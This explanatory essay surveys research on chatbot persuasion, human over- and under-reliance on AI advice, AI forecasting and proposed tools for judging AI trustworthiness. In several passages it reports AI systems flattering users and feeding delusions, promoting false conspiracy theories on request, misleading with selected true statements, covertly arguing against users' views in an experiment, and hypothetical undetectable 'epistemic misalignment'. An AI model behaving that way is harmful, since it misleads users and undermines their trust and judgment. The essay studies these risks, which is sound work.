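There is little direct evidence. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, doing research shifted people's political opinions by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This does not settle the question, because Williams compares AI with social media, not search engines. The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch used data to make a case similar to Williams's, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes. But part of his analysis had an AI talk to simulated users, and UnHerd (2026) objected that persuading another AI does not show what would persuade a person, particularly because AI systems tend to be agreeable.

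Even if chatbots pull people toward expert opinion, experts are sometimes wrong. Williams grants this, but the case for convergence only requires expert opinion to be more accurate than what people would otherwise have read. Matthews's own history shows the risk. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the American South. The networks gave the country a shared but limited and slanted picture of events.

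Williams also accepts that views may become less diverse. This can make a group less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. Suppose three people judge a question independently and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 90 percent of the time, because two of them are seldom wrong at once. If all three instead rely on one AI that is right 85 percent of the time, each does better, but the majority is right only 85 percent of the time. Real people's mistakes are never fully independent, so the loss would be smaller.

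Roper's main complaint is that society has exchanged media owners for AI companies, which have no interest in speaking truth to power. Grok's answers are the best reply, since they show that a model does not automatically share its owner's politics. But they show only how a model behaved when nobody had managed to make it answer differently. Three of the four leading models in the conspiracy experiment promoted false theories on request, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Williams's argument also works best while customers pay for useful answers, and that commercial incentive could change. Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that when advertisers pay for a free product, the company makes money by capturing attention.

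Matthews is least sure about flattery, because an AI that supports a user's delusions makes beliefs diverge instead of converge. He suspects that this affects a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that the threat of paying damages will push companies to fix it. Experiments offer some support. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, and an AI instructed to strengthen those views showed no sign of doing so. But experiments with short conversations cannot rule out delusions that may develop over weeks of talking to a chatbot.

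### How large is the risk?

If people cannot tell when an AI is misleading them, the danger depends on how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters and a group of professional canvassers in text conversations with British participants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Debaters who then practiced against the AI could match it only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

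*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. All the participants had also agreed to have a conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes.

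*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working in the real world.

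The experiment covered only one policy, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a widely used chatbot produced it nationwide. But a chatbot that slipped accurate corrections into everyday conversations might move people just as little. The large effects came from conversations openly about the disputed subject, which few people with entrenched beliefs may seek out.

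## Do people trust AI too little or too much, and what would make trust fit reliability?

Psychologists had evidence that people trust algorithms both too little and too much well before ChatGPT. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms people. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore named algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Newer experiments measure both errors at once by giving people a mix of right and wrong AI advice and counting how often they reject the right advice and accept the wrong advice.

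### Experiments that count both errors

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and accepted about 61 percent of the wrong advice. They judged 64 percent of the prices correctly, and would have judged 75 percent correctly if they had always followed the AI.

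In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let people consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, as Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports. When the advice was wrong, people solved only about 31 percent of the puzzles, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Rewards for correct answers, combined with feedback, did not remove the pattern.

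Expert trivia players did much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. By the paper's count, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 percent of opportunities and swapped a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7 percent. Teams were weakest when one of the two AIs repeated their mistake, and missed the correct answer in 64.5 percent of those cases.

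These players knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and could see how each system had performed in earlier rounds. They could also mute an AI teammate that kept answering too hastily, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so, although they usually muted it later than ideal. The tasks differ too much to say which of these advantages mattered most.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Neither is quite the same as misplaced trust, so the counts need careful reading. Someone who follows an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, and can't spot its mistakes, will accept all of its incorrect advice and still be trusting it sensibly. The car buyers made both errors on their task. They accepted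 most of the bad advice, but under-trust hurt their results more, and they would have done better by trusting the AI more.

### Why more trust, or less, is not enough

The car experiment shows why no single level of trust can be right. Let *a* be the share of correct advice that a person follows and *b* the share of wrong advice. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, the person's score is 0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *b*). If the person can't tell good advice from bad, *a* equals *b*, and each extra percentage point of trust raises the score by half a point. With an AI that is right only 40 percent of the time, it lowers the score by a fifth of a point. Even with the better AI, a person who trusts all advice equally can score at most 75 percent, while one who followed 95 percent of the correct advice and 60 percent of the wrong would score 81 percent.

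People need help telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and explanations are the obvious candidate. Mishra and colleagues varied whether participants saw the AI's reasons and whether they saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. People who saw both followed 77 percent of the correct advice, compared with 68 percent among those who saw neither. But they also rejected less of the wrong advice, 35 percent compared with 44 percent. Their scores rose because they agreed more with an AI that was usually right, not because they had become better at spotting its mistakes.

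Agreement between the photograph and the technical details was especially persuasive, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that this agreement was no guide to whether the advice was correct. In the trivia tournaments, however, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers. A trivia expert can check a clue, but an amateur reading a plausible paragraph about a car's condition may have little to check it against.

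An AI could also help by declining to answer instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the firm's AA-Omniscience test. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A confident answer to an obscure question is therefore more likely to be a guess from some of these models than from others.

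The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out how many questions a model can answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrong on half of the other 20, and declines to answer the rest. Then 10 of its 90 answers are wrong, or 11 percent. Another model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on only a tenth of the other 60, so 6 of its 46 answers are wrong, or 13 percent. The second model guesses on a much smaller share of the questions it can't answer, but its answers are slightly less reliable.

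Whether an AI sometimes declines to give advice can also affect how much of its other advice people accept. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people consistently sound AI advice on personal finance, but for some participants the AI withheld advice on some decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable then accepted more of the advice they did get, while those who did not tended to accept less. When the AI always advised, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less and less of its advice as the decisions went on. The researchers attribute this decline to fatigue from weighing each recommendation against their own judgment. The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that withholds advice only when it is unsure.

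### Forecasting, where a score can earn trust

Forecasting shows how people could learn whether to trust an AI without judging its arguments. A forecaster gives an event a probability before anyone knows the outcome, and the forecast can later be checked against what happened. One standard scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 95 percent to sound impressive raises the expected score to about 0.27. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, and readers need no expertise to compare their scores.

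By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were close to the best humans. The forecasting site Metaculus compares ten professional forecasters with AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the leading bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the professionals' lead in the latest round at 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

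The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a firm that sells their forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute's latest human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. It also suspected that some systems copy prediction markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had correlated almost perfectly, at 0.994, with the market prices it was shown. The objection about old human forecasts does not apply to the Metaculus result, which came from a new contest. Copying is a more serious concern for anyone who wants an AI to detect errors in market prices.

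AI's forecasting record has already changed at least one skeptic's mind. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged them close to top human performance, citing their tournament results and the speed of their research. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the results he cites are public.

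A score justifies trust only in the system that achieved it, and only on the kind of question it was tested on. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a general belief that AI forecasts well would be a poor guide to a bot chosen at random. Good Judgment also notes that Metaculus asks short-term questions. A good record on questions about the next few months justifies only limited trust in a forecast for 2050. If people come to trust forecasts enough to change what they do, the forecasts may start to affect the outcomes that are supposed to test them. Forethought raises this possibility but thinks it is a long way off.

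### Philosophy and strategy, where no score exists

Nothing like this exists for most of philosophy or for long-range strategy. The LessWrong reader who complained that AI could not judge a paper in an unfamiliar field also worried that quick, easily obtained feedback makes models better at pleasing people with plausible-sounding arguments, while philosophy, strategy and even much of economics fall behind. Another reader replied that models are weak at metacognition, or monitoring their own thinking, but are improving, and that developers are trying several ways to close the gap.

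Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. A comment under *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* argues that AI might have to learn as efficiently as people do to perform well in fields with little data, but that this would make it more capable at everything, including things nobody is ready for.

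The reply about metacognition may turn out to be correct, but it concerns how good the models will become, and outsiders would still need a way to find out whether they had become that good. Finnveden hopes to carry methods over from questions with known answers, and suggests training an AI to flag arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. If its warnings helped people on the questions with known answers, they might also be useful in ethics.

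### Checks that outsiders could run

Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought proposes independent evaluators who would publish reports on popular AI systems. They would estimate what share of a system's statements is clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and would run three further checks:

- Ask the same question while posing as different kinds of user, and look for contradictions.
- Ask pairs of similar questions, only one of which touches on politics or the developer's business, and see whether the system becomes evasive or changes its sources.
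- Have people talk to the AI about a topic, then quiz them on related questions. If they do worse than they otherwise would, the AI may be misleading them.

The first two checks work even where nobody knows the right answer. But a system can be consistent and wrong, so passing them is only weak evidence that it is reliable. The third check is the most informative, because it would catch an AI that misleads with carefully chosen true statements, as some did in the conspiracy experiments. The UK trial that compared chatbots with search engines was close to this kind of test, and the chatbots passed. However, the third check needs questions with known answers, and developers could prepare for the topics they expect.

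People also need to trust the evaluators. Finnveden wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust, so he suggests that groups with different politics each verify the same AI system. The groups could also train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether these converge. Convergence would be good evidence if the groups had worked independently, but weaker evidence if they had all started from the same few models and mostly the same internet text. The car experiment suggests that people would find it persuasive even then.

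Finnveden argues that timing also matters, because in many controversies people are behind a "veil of ignorance" and don't yet know which side AI-based methods will support. Each side expects a reliable method to confirm its views, so both have a reason to accept one now. Once the method gives an answer, the losing side has a reason to call it unreliable. Suppose two opponents are each 80 percent sure of being right, and a method gives the correct verdict 90 percent of the time. Although only one can win, each expects to do so with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent, so both would agree to use the method.

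Finnveden's example of an institution that could use this window is a non-partisan government agency, modeled on the US Congressional Budget Office, that would use AI to advise on policy. The argument depends on both sides believing that the method is fair. Someone who already thinks AI leans toward the other party expects to lose and has no reason to agree. Chatbots have also answered so many political questions that people already have a good idea which side AI would favor on familiar ones, so early agreement probably works better for questions that have not yet become partisan. Agreeing early also risks committing people to a method before anyone knows how good it is. They could reduce that risk by first agreeing on a test, and agreeing to the method only if it passes.

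### Forethought's five tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that would help people see what deserves their trust.

| Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Attach short, sourced context to misleading content anywhere on the internet |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag loaded language, weak arguments and misrepresented sources as people read or write |
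| Reliability tracking | Show how well the past statements of a person or organization have held up |
| Epistemic virtue evaluations | Test AI systems for bias, flattery, manipulation and overconfidence, and publish rankings |
| Provenance tracing | Show where a claim came from and how solid each link in the chain is |

The first extends a system already used on the social network X. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. In Forethought's version, an AI writes the note and a second AI predicts whether such a range of readers would approve. If so, the note appears at once, and readers' actual ratings are later used to check the predictions. Forethought estimates that this would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents per post, which is very little for a post that thousands of people read. Part of this tool already exists.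 Bots began writing notes on X in 2025, under the same human approval process as everyone else, and readers have approved some of them. But approval across party lines is only a proxy for truth. An AI that learns to predict approval could learn to write agreeable notes, and the most divisive questions may end up with no approved note.

Reliability tracking would start by collecting a public figure's past statements. An AI would sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did. Readers would see a separate rating for each type, so they could learn, for instance, that an executive is accurate about chips but overpromises on release dates. Early prototypes exist, and Forethought estimates that assessing one person could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

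Forethought expects the harder problems to be social. People with bad ratings would attack the tool, build rival tools or sue. For disputed facts, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the topic as controversial. Letting users choose could give two people opposite ratings of the same politician, which would leave their disagreement unresolved.

### The dangers of encouraging trust

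Forethought warns that efforts to build trust in such tools could backfire. The result could be trust lock-in, where people adopt a tool because they trust it and trust it because many others have adopted it, whether or not it deserves that trust. This could happen if a political group disguised a propaganda tool as a neutral one. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool would arrive early and, because of its owner's commercial interests, promote itself and disparage its rivals.

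In epistemic misalignment, an AI tool steers people away from the truth in ways nobody can detect. Training AI on users' approval could produce this. In Forethought's extreme example, AI tools lead a society to the wrong view of consciousness, so it hands the future to digital minds that are not conscious or mistreats ones that are. Using AI to check AI may not help if small errors in the first system grow as later systems build on it.

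The third danger, epistemic dependency, is that people who rely on AI gradually lose the habit of thinking critically. It makes the other two worse, since such people are less likely to notice a bad tool. Shaw and Nave's three experiments show people confidently accepting wrong answers while a chatbot is available, but don't establish that they lose the ability to reason without it. The trivia teams, which had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestions, cut their errors from 28 to 18 percent over successive rounds. That may reflect practice with the AI more than better reasoning, but it suggests that answering before consulting the AI is an easy safeguard.

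Despite these dangers, Forethought recommends getting some tools into use early, even before they are very good. It argues that this need not make bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will gain the first-mover advantage anyway, and if people who worry about lock-in hold back, they leave that advantage to others.

The reply works only if a rival would otherwise have launched just as early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful group's early tool has a 60 percent chance of deserving trust, a careless rival's has a 40 percent chance, and people who waited for good public tests would pick a deserving tool 80 percent of the time. If the rival is about to launch, the careful group raises the chance that people adopt a deserving tool from 40 to 60 percent by launching first. If nobody else is about to launch, launching early lowers that chance from 80 to 60 percent.

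Forecasting is the safest area in which to introduce AI tools early, because existing scores can show when a newer tool is better. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table, up from one shortly before. Tools for philosophical questions are the least safe to introduce early because they have no such scores, and tools that judge misinformation fall in between. Forethought wants misinformation tools to be open to inspection so that critics can show when one is failing. That would weaken lock-in only if users heard the criticism, and many might be relying on the same tool to decide which critics to believe.
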